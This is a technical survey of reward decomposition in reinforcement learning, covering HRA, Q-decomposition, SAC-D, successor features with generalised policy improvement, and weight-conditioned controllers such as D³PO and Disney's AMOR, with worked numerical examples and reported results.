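The algorithm keeps one table for each component, or one neural network with an output for each. Researchers call these estimators "heads". Head i has its own target, rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′), and the controller chooses the action with the highest weighted sum across the heads. The best next action for one component may differ from the best one for the sum, so the designer has to decide which a′ to use in the target.

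### Three choices of next action

*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), in which each head is trained as if the next action will be the best one for its own component. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) had instead recommended Sarsa, a learning rule that uses the action the controller actually takes next. Juozapaitis and colleagues used the action that is best for the sum, in an algorithm they call decomposed-reward Q-learning.

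| Rule | Next action in every head's target | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Own-best | The best action for that head's component | HRA |
| Taken-action | The action the controller takes next | Q-decomposition with Sarsa |
| Joint-best | The best action for the weighted sum | Decomposed-reward Q-learning |

Suppose that a lander is about to enter a state in which the heads have these values, with both weights equal to 1:

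| Action in the next state | Crash | Fuel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire the main engine | −5 | −8 | −13 |
| Do nothing | −20 | 0 | −20 |

Under the own-best rule, the crash head uses −5, its value if the engine fires, and the fuel head uses 0, its value if the engine doesn't fire. These add up to −5, a total that neither action can achieve. Under the joint-best rule, both heads use their values for firing the engine, −5 and −8.

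The taken-action rule usually gives the same numbers as the joint-best rule, but a learning controller sometimes takes a random action to explore. If it does so on 10 per cent of steps and picks evenly between these two actions, it chooses to do nothing on 5 per cent of steps. The heads then learn from averages of −5.75 and −7.6.

Russell and Zimdars describe each head as a "subagent" with its own reward and learning process. The subagents send their Q-values to an arbitrator, which picks the action with the highest sum. Russell and Zimdars argue that this is better than having each subagent recommend an action. If the crash subagent recommends full throttle and the fuel subagent recommends none, the arbitrator needs their Q-values to determine that half throttle is nearly as good for both. They report that the system reaches a globally optimal policy if every subagent uses Sarsa, but not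 if each uses Q-learning on its own reward.

Juozapaitis and colleagues point out a drawback of using Sarsa for explanations: its values describe the controller that explores during training, but designers usually switch exploration off afterwards. Suppose a controller walks along the edge of a cliff and, on 10 per cent of steps, moves in one of four directions at random. It steps over the edge 2.5 per cent of the time, so a 10-point penalty for falling lowers its reward by 0.25 points per step on average. The cliff head's values will include this risk even if the finished controller never falls. Exploring less doesn't fully solve the problem, because an explanation also needs accurate values for the actions that the controller rejects, and the controller learns those values by trying those actions.

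### Why the own-best rule overestimates

The lander's impossible total of −5 is an instance of a general inequality. If no weight is negative, then for every action a

Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ(s′, a) ≤ Σᵢ wᵢ maxᵦ Qᵢ(s′, b)

because each term on the right uses that component's best action, b, and so is at least as large as the matching term on the left. This holds for every a, including the best one for the sum. Therefore

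maxₐ Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ(s′, a) ≤ Σᵢ wᵢ maxₐ Qᵢ(s′, a)

The joint-best rule uses the left side and the own-best rule uses the right. With positive weights, the two sides are equal only if a single action is best for every component.

In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) use this inequality to show that own-best values overestimate states where the components favour different actions.

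An overestimate does no harm if it is the same for every action, but it tends to be larger for actions that keep several options open. Laroche and colleagues give an example in which a controller can stay where it is or collect one of two rewards, which ends the episode. Suppose that each reward is worth 10 points and γ is 0.9. Collecting one scores 10. Each head calculates the value of staying as if the controller will collect that head's reward on the next step, so staying scores 9 + 9 = 18, and the controller stays forever and earns nothing.

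Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. They compare it to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't choose between food and water. A coin toss would break the donkey's tie, but adding randomness doesn't help the controller, because it gives staying a strictly higher score than moving toward either reward.

Attractors can also arise when collecting one reward leaves the others available. In one example, a character in a maze stands against a wall with three fruits, each two steps away in a different direction. A fruit that the character can eat on its next move is worth 1. Moving towards one fruit takes the character further from the other two, so this move scores γ + 2γ³. Walking into the wall leaves the character in place and scores 3γ². With γ = 0.9, walking into the wall scores higher (2.43 against 2.36). With γ = 0.4, moving towards a fruit scores higher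 (0.53 against 0.48). The scores cross at γ = 0.5.

Laroche and colleagues prove that a state cannot be an attractor if every move is reversible, no reward is negative and γ is at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions. With four directions, the limit is one third, so the controller must be very short-sighted. Attractors also cannot occur if no action is worse for any component than losing a turn. Some scheduling problems have this property, but navigation doesn't, because walking away from a goal is worse than standing still.

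### CliffWorld

Juozapaitis and colleagues compared the three rules in CliffWorld, a grid small enough to calculate the true values exactly. Cells can contain cliffs, gold, treasure or a monster, each with its own reward component. The reward is −10 for a cliff, 10 for gold, and 1 and 15 for the two treasures. Reaching a cliff, a treasure or the monster ends the episode. The best policy is to go around the cliffs to the larger treasure.

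The agents that used the joint-best and taken-action rules learned this policy. The HRA agent reached the cell directly below the treasure, where one move up would have earned it, but then kept pushing against the wall to its right until the episode ended.

The heads' values explain this behaviour. Moving up ends the episode, so its value is 15 points of treasure and no gold. After a push against the wall, the treasure is still one move away, so the treasure head's value for pushing is 0.99 × 15 = 14.85 points. The gold head adds value too, because its estimate is based on the agent going to fetch the gold. The cliff and monster heads' estimates are based on the agent avoiding both hazards, so neither lowers the score. Pushing therefore scores higher than moving up if the gold head adds more than 0.15 points. With γ = 0.99, 10 points of gold would be enough even 400 steps away.

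The gold head's forecast would be right for an agent that maximised only gold. The actual agent never collects any, because on the next step the treasure head again favours staying near the treasure and the gold head again favours continuing the episode.

To measure how misleading the heads were, Juozapaitis and colleagues paused at points during training and calculated the true component values of the policy the agent would follow without exploration. They averaged the absolute differences between these values and the learned ones. The average difference fell to nearly zero for the joint-best and taken-action rules but remained large for HRA. An explanation based on HRA's heads would therefore describe rewards the agent was not going to collect.

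The agents used a linear network with one input for each grid position. Like a table, such a network can store a separate number for every position and action, so limited network capacity can't explain HRA's errors. The same three rules gave similar results in Lunar Lander with a small neural network. HRA's policy kept getting worse, while the other two agents learned to land consistently.

### What the convergence theorem covers

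If every head uses a table, sees the full state and follows the joint-best rule, splitting the reward makes no difference to the policy the controller learns. Let a⁺ be the best next action for the sum, and let α be the step size, which sets how far each update moves a stored value. Adding the weighted updates of all the heads gives

Σᵢ wᵢ[(1 − α)Qᵢ(s, a) + α(rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a⁺))] = (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α(r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′))

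The right side is the ordinary Q-learning update for the total reward. Laroche and colleagues proved this equivalence in the first version of their paper, in April 2017. The sum therefore converges to the optimal Q-function under the standard theory of Q-learning.

An explanation needs more than a correct sum, because two heads could be wrong by equal and opposite amounts. The theorem of Juozapaitis and colleagues covers the individual heads. With probability 1, each converges to its component's true value under the optimal policy. The conditions are the usual ones for Q-learning: the algorithm must update every pair of state and action infinitely often, and its step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate. (They must add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.)

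The usual convergence proof doesn't apply directly, because it relies on each update moving the estimates towards a fixed answer. Early in training, a head's target can change whenever the best action for the sum changes, even if that head's own values haven't. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that the updates do meet this condition after a finite number of steps.

When optimal policies tie, the "true value" of a component is less clear, because it can differ between the policies even though the total is the same. For example, when the delivery vehicle's weight on speed is exactly 0.375, policies B and C are both optimal, but B scores 7 on speed and C scores 2.

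The theorem also doesn't cover neural networks. In the neural version, the algorithm stores past steps with their separate rewards and trains on random batches of them. A periodically updated copy of the network picks the next action with the highest summed value, and each head learns to predict its own reward plus the copy's discounted value for that action. This applies the joint-best rule consistently, but adjusting the network's output for one state also changes its outputs for others. The near-zero error in CliffWorld is good evidence for table-like problems, but larger networks have to be tested separately.

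### Why simpler sub-problems can still help

Van Seijen and colleagues accepted that HRA would generally not find the best policy, because an easier learning target can produce a better controller when experience is limited. If a character must collect five fruits, the optimal value depends on the order in which it visits them, and there are 120 possible orders. An own-best head for a single fruit has to learn only how far away that fruit is.

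Laroche and colleagues tested this idea without trial and error. They calculated exact values for a 5 × 5 grid with five fruits and trained networks to reproduce them from 1,000 examples. When the exact values guided the character, it collected fruit much more efficiently with the true optimal return than with the own-best sum. The own-best sum gave better results with the trained networks. Training sped up further when the network had a separate output for each fruit. The advantage tended to disappear as γ approached 1, because of attractors.

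Van Seijen and colleagues compared HRA with DQN, a standard form of Q-learning with a neural network, on their own fruit-collection task. The task used a 10 × 10 grid with fruit at five of ten possible locations. Both methods used the same network, which had ten heads and a fixed final layer that added their outputs. DQN trained the network on the total, while HRA trained each head on one fruit location. HRA collected the fruit in clearly fewer steps. It improved further when each head received only the character's position and the state of its own fruit, but the same restriction made DQN worse.

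The best HRA results on this task, however, came from a fourth option, in which each head averages over all possible next actions, as if the controller were going to move at random. Every head then estimates values for the same random policy, so the values add up correctly and there are no attractors. The values overstate danger, because a character that moves at random near a ghost will often walk into it. Choosing the action with the highest sum still gives a much better policy than moving at random, and van Seijen and colleagues found that it worked well in many navigation tasks.

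HRA's best-known result, in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, also used the random-policy rule. The player eats pellets and fruit in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Van Seijen and colleagues gave each object its own reward component and added a penalty of 1,000 points for touching a ghost. They learned nearly 1,800 value functions, one for reaching each location in the maze. The software calculated an object's value by multiplying the function for its current location by the object's reward. The full game has about 10⁷⁷ possible states, but each function had to handle only about 1,000, so a table could store its values.

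| | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human player | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier published score | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C with objects already separated | 2,423 | 589 |

Van Seijen and colleagues compared HRA with A3C, a deep-learning method. They gave A3C a similar version of the screen, with the objects in separate channels, and trained it for 800 million frames, while HRA trained for about 150 million. The comparison suggests that finding the objects on the screen was not the main obstacle. But HRA also benefited from a hand-designed split of the reward, knowledge of how objects relate to locations, and two special heads that encouraged exploration, so the scores don't isolate the effect of decomposition.

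The controller also needed normalisation. Without it, the score rose to about 10,000 and then fell, because the values of the last few pellets were too small to outweigh the negative value of the ghosts. Van Seijen and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the combined value of the edible objects to between 0 and 1 and reducing the ghost multiplier to −10. As a result, the controller no longer maximised a fixed weighted sum of the components.

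Laroche and colleagues compared the rules more directly in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of the game with 75 possible fruit positions and two ghosts. The agent gained 1 point for eating a fruit and lost 10 for touching a ghost.

| Rule | γ | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Own-best | 0.4 | Close to the best possible score |
| Own-best | 0.9 | Went to the centre and stayed until a ghost came near |
| Random-policy | 0.9 | Rarely ate all the fruit |
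| Joint-best | 0.9 | Close to the best possible score |

The own-best rule with γ = 0.4 learned slightly faster than the joint-best rule and usually finished about 20 turns sooner. Going to the nearest fruit is a good strategy in this maze, so short-sightedness did little harm. It did much more harm when Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards. With γ = 0.4, a fruit the character can eat in ten moves adds only 0.0001 points to the current value, which the noise easily hides. The joint-best rule with γ = 0.9 performed better even when its noise had 100 times the variance.

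The joint-best rule was not guaranteed to converge in Pac-Boy, because each fruit head received only the character's position and the state of its own fruit, which wasn't enough to determine the action with the highest summed value. It still converged in all the experiments. A hybrid also performed well with a high γ. It used the own-best rule for the ghosts, which the character only has to avoid, and the joint-best rule for the fruit.

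### Heads with different reward scales

A programmer who wants to reuse a head in another controller faces the problem of scale. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) studies this problem in a 5 × 5 grid where a rabbit must find food and avoid a wolf. Each objective has its own module, a head with its own reward and view of the state. The food module tracks only the rabbit and the food, and the wolf module only the rabbit and the wolf. Each module needs 625 states, compared with 15,625 for a single learner that tracks all three.

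The food module gives 1 point for eating and −0.1 for every other step. The wolf module gives −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for every other step. Simpkins and Isbell first trained the modules with Sarsa and added their values, which is equivalent to Q-decomposition. They then multiplied the wolf module's rewards by 10, as if another programmer had written it on a different scale. The rabbit's final score dropped because the wolf module now counted for much more in the sum than the food module.

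Their alternative, Arbi-Q, uses an arbitrator that learns which module to follow in each state, instead of adding the modules' values. The chosen module then selects the action it ranks highest. Multiplying a module's rewards by 10 doesn't change which action that is, so it didn't affect Arbi-Q's performance. Arbi-Q also performed equally well whether the modules used Sarsa or Q-learning.

The arbitrator needs its own reward that expresses the overall goal. In this experiment, it earned 1 point for food, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. Simpkins and Isbell scored both methods with these same values, so Arbi-Q was trained on the test measure while the summed modules were not. The result is good evidence that Arbi-Q tolerates changes of scale, but the designer still has to set the trade-off in the arbitrator's reward.

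Arbi-Q is also less useful for explaining a compromise. If one action is second-best for both modules, adding the modules' values may select it, but an arbitrator that always takes one module's highest-valued action normally won't. The arbitrator doesn't compare the modules' values, so the differences between those values don't explain its choice.

### SAC-D, an actor-critic version

The table-based rules compare every available action, which is impossible when an action is a continuous quantity such as the torque on a joint. Actor-critic methods instead use a policy network, the actor, to choose actions, and pair it with a critic, here a Q-function network. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a general way to add component values to these methods by giving the critic one output for each component. Each output learns from its own reward, and the weighted sum of the outputs trains the actor.

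Their main example, SAC-D, extends soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC adds an entropy bonus to the reward, which keeps the policy from settling too early on one action. It also trains twin critics and uses the lower of their two estimates, because a policy that seeks out high values will otherwise exploit any that are too high by mistake. Each round of SAC-D has these steps:

1. Draw a batch of past steps from storage. Each contains a state, an action, the next state and a list of component rewards.
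2. Sample a next action, a′, from the current policy.
3. Add the entropy bonus to the list as an extra component, with reward −γα log π(a′|s′). Here α sets the size of the bonus, which is larger when a′ was an unlikely choice.
4. Calculate the composite value of a′ with a slowly updated copy of each critic, and select the copy that gives the lower total.
5. Set each component's target to its own reward plus γ times the selected copy's output for that component. Train both critics towards these targets.
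6. Adjust the actor to increase the lower of the two critics' composite values, together with the entropy of its choices.
7. Move each copy 0.5 per cent of the way towards the critic it follows.

Step 3 of the algorithm printed in the paper has a plus sign, but the paper's formula for ordinary SAC has a minus sign, the sign that rewards randomness.

SAC-D uses the same sampled action for every component, so it avoids the inconsistency of the own-best rule. But it has a milder form of Sarsa's problem, because its critics learn the values of a policy that chooses actions partly at random, whereas MacGlashan and colleagues switched the randomness off when they tested the policy.

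Step 4 differs from the most obvious extension of SAC, which would take the lower estimate separately for each component. Suppose that the twin critics give these values:

| | Progress | Energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | 10 | −4 | 6 |
| Critic 2 | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| Lower value of each component | 8 | −4 | 4 |
| Lower total (SAC-D) | 10 | −4 | 6 |

Taking the minimum for each component separately gives a total of 4, lower than either critic's estimate. This pessimism can grow with the number of components. SAC-D instead uses both outputs of critic 1, because the actor is trained to increase the total and can exploit errors only in the total.

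The other addition, conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), changes how the critics learn. Their outputs share hidden layers, so a change that improves one component's forecast can make another's worse. CAGrad keeps each update close to the average of the components' individual updates and, within that limit, maximises the improvement for whichever component improves least. In practice, it often gives less weight to a component with a very large error, which stops that component from dominating the shared layers. MacGlashan and colleagues call the resulting algorithm SAC-D-CAGrad.

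### Results on eight environments

MacGlashan and colleagues compared SAC with three versions of SAC-D on Lunar Lander, two versions of a two-legged walker (one with obstacles), and five simulated bodies called Hopper, Half Cheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. They trained each method ten times per environment. They kept the published settings for SAC to test whether component values could be added without further tuning.

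| Version | Minimum of the twin critics | CAGrad | Overall result compared with SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-D-Naive | For each component | No | Significantly worse |
| SAC-D | For the total | No | Similar or slightly worse, but much worse on Ant |
| SAC-D-CAGrad | For the total | Yes | Slightly better, with more varied scores |

SAC-D-CAGrad had its clearest advantage on the walker with obstacles. In these runs, collecting experience and training the networks happened on separate computers, so a slower algorithm could have trained on a different mix of data. MacGlashan and colleagues repeated the comparison with one training step for each step of experience, and SAC-D-CAGrad was still ahead after a million steps. They suggest that learning several forecasts may sometimes improve the shared layers, but don't claim to know when.

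The extra calculations slow training. On the same walker, SAC completed 174 training steps per second, SAC-D 142 and SAC-D-CAGrad only 26. SAC-D-CAGrad can therefore take nearly seven times as long as SAC to reach the same performance, even when both need the same number of steps, although MacGlashan and colleagues say a faster way to solve CAGrad's inner problem might reduce the difference.

On Ant, a four-legged body, SAC-D without CAGrad did worse than every other method because its heads had little chance to learn what happens when an episode ends. An ending removes all future rewards for progress and staying healthy, and all future penalties for effort, at once. Even an untrained Ant seldom falls, so the stored experience contains few endings.

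Splitting the reward can make such an error much larger. Suppose one head predicts 300 points for progress and another predicts −200 for effort, but the episode is about to end and both true values are 0. The critic trains on squared errors, which are 90,000 and 40,000 for the separate heads. A single critic that predicts only the total, 100, would have a squared error of 10,000, because the two errors partly cancel.

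To check this explanation, MacGlashan and colleagues trained SAC and SAC-D on a version of Ant in which episodes never end early. Both did better than before, the gap between them shrank considerably, and SAC-D's training errors were far smaller. CAGrad also fixed most of the problem on the original task by giving less weight to the heads with very large errors. The component values can therefore have large errors even when the composite score is good, so a designer who adds separate heads has to check each one.

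### Recent uses in agents and robots

Component values also let a user change a controller's priorities after training. *Strategy Masking* (2025) learns separate values for different kinds of behaviour, then hides some of them when the agent chooses an action. A user could, for example, remove the incentive for an unwanted behaviour without retraining the agent.

As with re-scoring under new weights, the remaining values still describe the old policy. If a lander's fuel head is left out of the sum, the crash head's estimates are still based on the lander saving fuel later in the flight. If the remaining values are accurate, choosing the action with the highest remaining sum does at least as well on those components as the old policy did. This guarantee does not hold for own-best values, because each head describes a different policy.

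Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation*, use a critic with two heads to train robot arms on real hardware, with a person stepping in to correct mistakes. One head is for completing the task and the other is for grasping. Two actors share this critic, one that moves the arm and one that opens or closes the gripper. The grasp reward combines a potential-based shaping reward, calculated from the gripper's width or torque, with a penalty for switching the gripper between open and closed.

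Li and colleagues found that a single critic became unstable on real camera images, although the same system learned in simulation even with artificial noise in the images. They argue that separate heads help because each reward depends mainly on different information. The reward for completing the task depends mostly on the front camera and the arm's position, while the reward for grasping depends on the wrist camera and the state of the gripper.

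| Task | Earlier method | Two-headed system |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing a tennis ball | 60% | 80% |
| Picking up and placing a banana | 60% | 90% |
| Moving a block (simulated humanoid) | 25% | 95% |

The new system also learned a task at which the earlier method consistently failed. But besides splitting the reward, it changed how the gripper learns and made both actors share one critic, so these gains can't be attributed to the separate heads alone.

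Li and colleagues call their critic a hybrid reward architecture, after van Seijen and colleagues' method, but it learns from the actions the current actors choose, as SAC-D does, rather than from each head's own best action. Unlike SAC-D, the critic adds an entropy bonus for the gripper to the task head's target. The task head's output therefore combines a forecast of task success with this bonus, and anyone using it to explain the robot's behaviour would need to separate them.

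## One controller for many weightings

Re-scoring a stored policy under new weights gives that policy's new total, but not the total that retraining would achieve. A designer with several stored policies can often get closer to the retrained result without any further training by letting a controller switch between them from one action to the next.

### Combining stored policies

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, 2016) developed this method for an agent whose reward changes while its surroundings stay the same. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features, which can be any quantities measured at each step. A policy's **successor features** are the expected discounted sums of those features. If the features are the reward components, the successor features are the component values. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (*Optimistic Linear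 Support and Successor Features*, 2022) prove this equivalence, so an algorithm that learns one can also learn the other.

The rule for combining policies is called **generalised policy improvement** (GPI). In each state, the controller re-scores every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest score:

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxⱼ Σᵢ wᵢQᵢʲ(s, a)

Here Qᵢʲ is the value of component i under stored policy j.

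Suppose a delivery vehicle passes two junctions and chooses a road at each one.

| Junction | Road | Speed | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Motorway | 6 | 1 |
| First | Lane | 2 | 3 |
| Second | Motorway | 5 | 0 |
| Second | Lane | 2 | 6 |

The designer has stored a fast policy, which always takes the motorway and scores (11, 1), and a thrifty policy, which always takes the lane and scores (4, 9). With new weights of 1 and 1, their totals are 12 and 13. At the first junction, GPI compares four scores:

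| Road taken now | Policy followed afterwards | Component values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Fast | (11, 1) | 12 |
| Motorway | Thrifty | (8, 7) | 15 |
| Lane | Fast | (7, 3) | 10 |
| Lane | Thrifty | (4, 9) | 13 |

The vehicle takes the motorway. At the second junction the lane scores 8 and the motorway 5, so the vehicle takes the lane and finishes with 15 points, more than either stored policy earns.

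Each total in the table comes from a single policy, so the vehicle can achieve it. The own-best rule of the Hybrid Reward Architecture would have added the best speed after the motorway (11) to the best economy after it (7), giving a total of 18 that no route can achieve.

Barreto and colleagues prove that, if the stored values are exact, the GPI policy does at least as well as the best stored policy from every state. If the values are wrong by up to ε, it may fall short of that policy by up to 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 that is 200ε, so errors of 0.1 points could leave it as much as 20 points behind.

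The guarantee applies only to the weighted total. In the example, economy falls from 9 under the thrifty policy to 7 under GPI. GPI also doesn't always find the best policy. Suppose the first junction also has a ring road, which earns nothing but leads to three exits worth (10, 0), (0, 8) and (9, 7). The third exit would give a total of 16, but the fast policy would take the first exit and the thrifty policy the second, so GPI scores the ring road at 10 and never takes it. GPI can choose a current action that none of the old policies would choose, but it scores that action as if one of them will make every later choice.

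A second theorem limits the loss compared with the best possible policy, provided that each stored policy was optimal for its own weights:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φₘₐₓ × d + ε)

Here φₘₐₓ is the greatest possible length of the feature vector on one step, and d is the distance from the new weights to the nearest weights with a stored policy. With γ = 0.99, φₘₐₓ = 1, d = 0.1 and exact values, the loss is at most 20 points, while weights of length 1 allow returns between −100 and 100. The bound is loose, but it shows that stored policies are most useful for weights close to those they were trained on.

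Both theorems assume the environment's dynamics stay the same. The loss bound also assumes the new reward is a weighted sum of the stored features. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the performance guarantees to rewards without this form.

Barreto and colleagues tested the method on an agent that crossed four rooms to reach a goal and could collect three classes of object on the way. The rewards for the three classes changed every 20,000 steps, 250 times in all. Successor features with GPI got more than twice the average return of an earlier method for reusing policies, which got about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. In another test, a simulated two-joint arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions and also improved on the other 8. Its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so it also learned to predict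 its distance from the untrained targets.

### Choosing the next weighting to train on

How well GPI performs depends on which policies the designer has stored. Ideally they form a convex coverage set, which contains an optimal policy for every choice of weights. Since there are infinitely many weightings, an algorithm needs a way to pick a few whose optimal policies make up the whole set.

It needs to consider only the **corner weights**, which are the weights at which the best stored policy changes, together with the extreme weightings that put everything on one component. With two components, this is because a single stored policy is best between neighbouring corners and its total is a straight line, while the best achievable total, V*(w), is convex. A convex function minus a straight line is also convex, so the gap between the two totals is largest at one of those corners.

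For the four delivery policies described earlier, the search could begin at the extremes. Training on speed alone finds A, with scores of (10, 2), and training on economy alone finds C, with (2, 10). A and C tie at a speed weight of 0.5, where both score 6. Training there finds B, which scores 7. The new corners are at 0.375 and 0.625, and training at either one finds nothing better than 7. No untrained corners remain, so the algorithm can stop after five training runs. It has found A, B and C and shown that no other policy scores higher at any weighting.

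When there are several corners, optimistic linear support picks the one where training could gain the most. In the example, V* equals 10 at both extremes, so by convexity it can be at most 10 at the corner between them. The stored policies score 6 there, so training could gain up to 4, but it gains only 1.

*Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues, 2023) presents GPI-LS, an algorithm that ranks the corners by how much better GPI does at each one than the best single stored policy. This gain is certain to be achievable. In the two-junction example, the fast and thrifty policies tie at 6.33 when the speed weight is 8/15. GPI scores 7.53 there, so a policy at least 1.2 points better must exist. GPI-LS then trains a new policy for the chosen weights, starting from the best stored one, and discards any policy that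 is no longer best for any weighting.

GPI-LS stops only when it has finished training at every corner. A predicted gain of zero is not enough to end the search, because GPI can miss improvements, as it did with the ring road. If each training run finds an optimal policy, the search ends after a finite number of runs and the set is complete. If each run gets only within some margin of the optimum, the finished set is within a bounded margin of the optimum for every weighting. With neural networks, the size of that margin is usually unknown.

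The number of corners can also grow rapidly with the number of components. Ambadkar and colleagues tested GPI-LS on tasks with two to nine components and report that it did not finish any of them within five days.

### Giving the weights to the network

A **weight-conditioned policy** replaces the collection of policies with one network that takes the weights as an extra input. At the start of each training episode, the software draws random weights. It gives them to the network along with the state and uses them to compute the weighted sum of the reward components. After training, a user can enter any weights and immediately see the resulting behaviour.

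The critic also needs the weights as an input, even if it predicts each component's unweighted return. A robot whose weights favour saving energy will move differently from one whose weights favour speed, so the same starting state leads to different returns on every component.

Training often produces a network that largely ignores this input and behaves similarly under all weights. A compromise that scores moderately well under every weighting is easier to learn than a range of behaviours. Similar behaviour is sometimes correct, however. For the four delivery policies, B is the best choice for every speed weight from 0.375 to 0.625, so a perfect weight-conditioned policy would behave identically across that range.

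Ambadkar and colleagues discourage this collapse with an extra term in the training loss. For each set of weights w, their algorithm, D³PO, creates a slightly different set w′ and adds a penalty proportional to

(KL[π(·|s, w), π(·|s, w′)] − α|w − w′|)²

KL measures how different the two sets of action probabilities are, and |w − w′| is the total change in the weights. The penalty is zero when behaviour changes in proportion to the weights, at a rate set by α. It therefore applies to a policy that stays the same over the range where B is best, and to one that switches abruptly from B to C. Covering more trade-offs may reduce performance somewhat at particular weights.

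D³PO was compared with five earlier methods on simulated robots and a model of a building, using 5 million steps of experience for each. Expected utility is the average weighted return over randomly drawn weights. The last column gives D³PO's hypervolume divided by the highest hypervolume among the earlier methods.

| Task | Components | Best earlier expected utility | D³PO expected utility | Hypervolume ratio |
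|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 | 234 | 248 | 1.1 |
| Hopper | 3 | 162 | 176 | 1.3 |
| Ant | 2 | 216 | 398 | 2.5 |
| Ant | 3 | 136 | 222 | 3.4 |
| Humanoid | 2 | 367 | 556 | 1.9 |
| Building | 9 | 3,440 | 3,500 | 1.2 |

Another common measure, sparsity, is based on the gaps between neighbouring policies on the front, and researchers usually treat a low value as good. On the humanoid, several earlier methods scored zero because they had found only one policy, which left no gaps. D³PO also ended up with a single policy on the humanoid when Ambadkar and colleagues removed the penalty. It did so again when they kept the penalty but weighted the components before applying PPO's limit on each update, so the penalty alone does not prevent collapse.

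Kubo and colleagues approach the problem by changing what the weights mean. Their rule, described earlier, reduces the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. In its smoothed version, the training weight on component k is proportional to

ωₖ exp(ωₖ(Iₖ − Jₖ)/τ)

where ωₖ is the user's preference, Iₖ the ideal return, Jₖ the current return and τ the amount of smoothing. Suppose the delivery vehicle's ideal point is (10, 10), the preferences are 2/7 for speed and 5/7 for economy, and τ is 0.5. If the vehicle is using B, speed gets only 3 per cent of the training weight. If it is using C, speed gets 97 per cent. Training therefore pushes the vehicle away from both corners towards a mixture.

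With weights that move this much, a learner that fully optimised each new sum would jump back and forth between the two extreme policies, A and C. Kubo and colleagues prevent this by making each new policy a modification of the previous one:

πₖ₊₁(a|s) ∝ πₖ(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/α)

Here k is the number of updates, and a larger α makes each change smaller. For problems small enough to store in a table, they prove that the shortfall from the best score shrinks at least as fast as 1/k. They also prove that if the policy initially changes continuously with the user's preferences, it still does after any number of updates.

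The proofs do not cover the neural-network version, but on eight standard tasks it had the best average rank for hypervolume among the recent methods tested. The drawback is that a user can't tell from a preference of 2/7 how much economy the vehicle will give up for a point of speed, although the preference helps determine where the policy should end up.

### The Disney controller

*AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Disney Research, describes a weight-conditioned controller that works on a physical robot. The researchers trained it to copy recorded human movements, using a simulated humanoid with 36 movable joint axes and a two-legged robot with 20. The recordings often contain impossible movements, such as feet that slide or sink into the floor, so the controller has to give up accuracy somewhere. The reward has seven components, and fixed scales multiply their terms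 before the user's weights apply.

| Component | What it penalises | Scale, humanoid | Scale, robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper body | Errors in joint angles and body height | 1 | 7 |
| Lower body | Errors in joint angles | 1 | 7 |
| Feet | Errors in ankle angles | 1 | 7 |
| Hands and feet | Errors in position, orientation and velocity | 1 | 1 |
| Root | Errors in the body's orientation | 1 | 1 |
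| Velocity | Errors in the body's linear and turning velocity | 1 | 2 |
| Smoothness | Torque, joint acceleration and abrupt changes in action | 0.000001 to 0.00001 | 0.0000025 to 1.5 |

The scale on changes in action is 0.00001 for the humanoid and 1.5 for the robot. A smoothness weight of one seventh therefore penalises the same change 150,000 times as heavily on the robot, so "equal weights" mean different things for the two bodies.

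Every component also includes the same constant bonus for staying upright. Since the weights add up to 1, the total always contains exactly one full bonus, so a user cannot accidentally remove it by changing the weights.

During training, the software draws all seven weights at random at the start of each episode, with every combination equally likely, and keeps them fixed throughout. A given component receives more than half the total weight in only one episode in 64, so the network rarely trains on extreme settings. Training took about five days for each body on one graphics card, which ran 8,192 simulations in parallel.

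Alegre and colleagues then tried 8,192 random weightings on each of three movements: standing idle, walking and dancing. None of the resulting value vectors dominated another for the same movement, so the network had learned real trade-offs rather than better and worse versions of one behaviour. It learned them even though the algorithm adds the weighted components before applying PPO's limit, the order that Ambadkar and colleagues blame for collapse.

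This test compares the network's behaviours only with one another, and a controller trained for one weighting might outperform them. When Alegre and colleagues trained such a controller with equal weights, it learned faster and ended training with a higher reward. They expect longer training to narrow the gap.

The first motion tried on the physical robot was a dance performed in place. With equal weights, the joints shook far more than in simulation. Raising the smoothness weight reduced the shaking and brought the robot's movements closer to the simulated ones, and the difference was audible in the motors.

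They also taught the robot a double pirouette, which they say the best earlier controller with fixed weights could not do. No single set of weights was enough, because the robot needed a high weight on velocity at the start to build up spin and a higher weight on smoothness at the end to come out of the turn cleanly. They found these weights by adjusting them directly on the robot, which took about a day. With a conventional controller, each new set of weights would have required another five days of training. The weight-conditioned controller also takes five days to train, but only once, so it saves time from the second set of weights onwards.

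These demonstrations cover two movements on one robot and do not include success rates. The pirouette also involved changing the weights during the movement, which never happened within a training episode. The policy acts at each moment as if the current weights will last, so the person tuning them has to allow for later changes.

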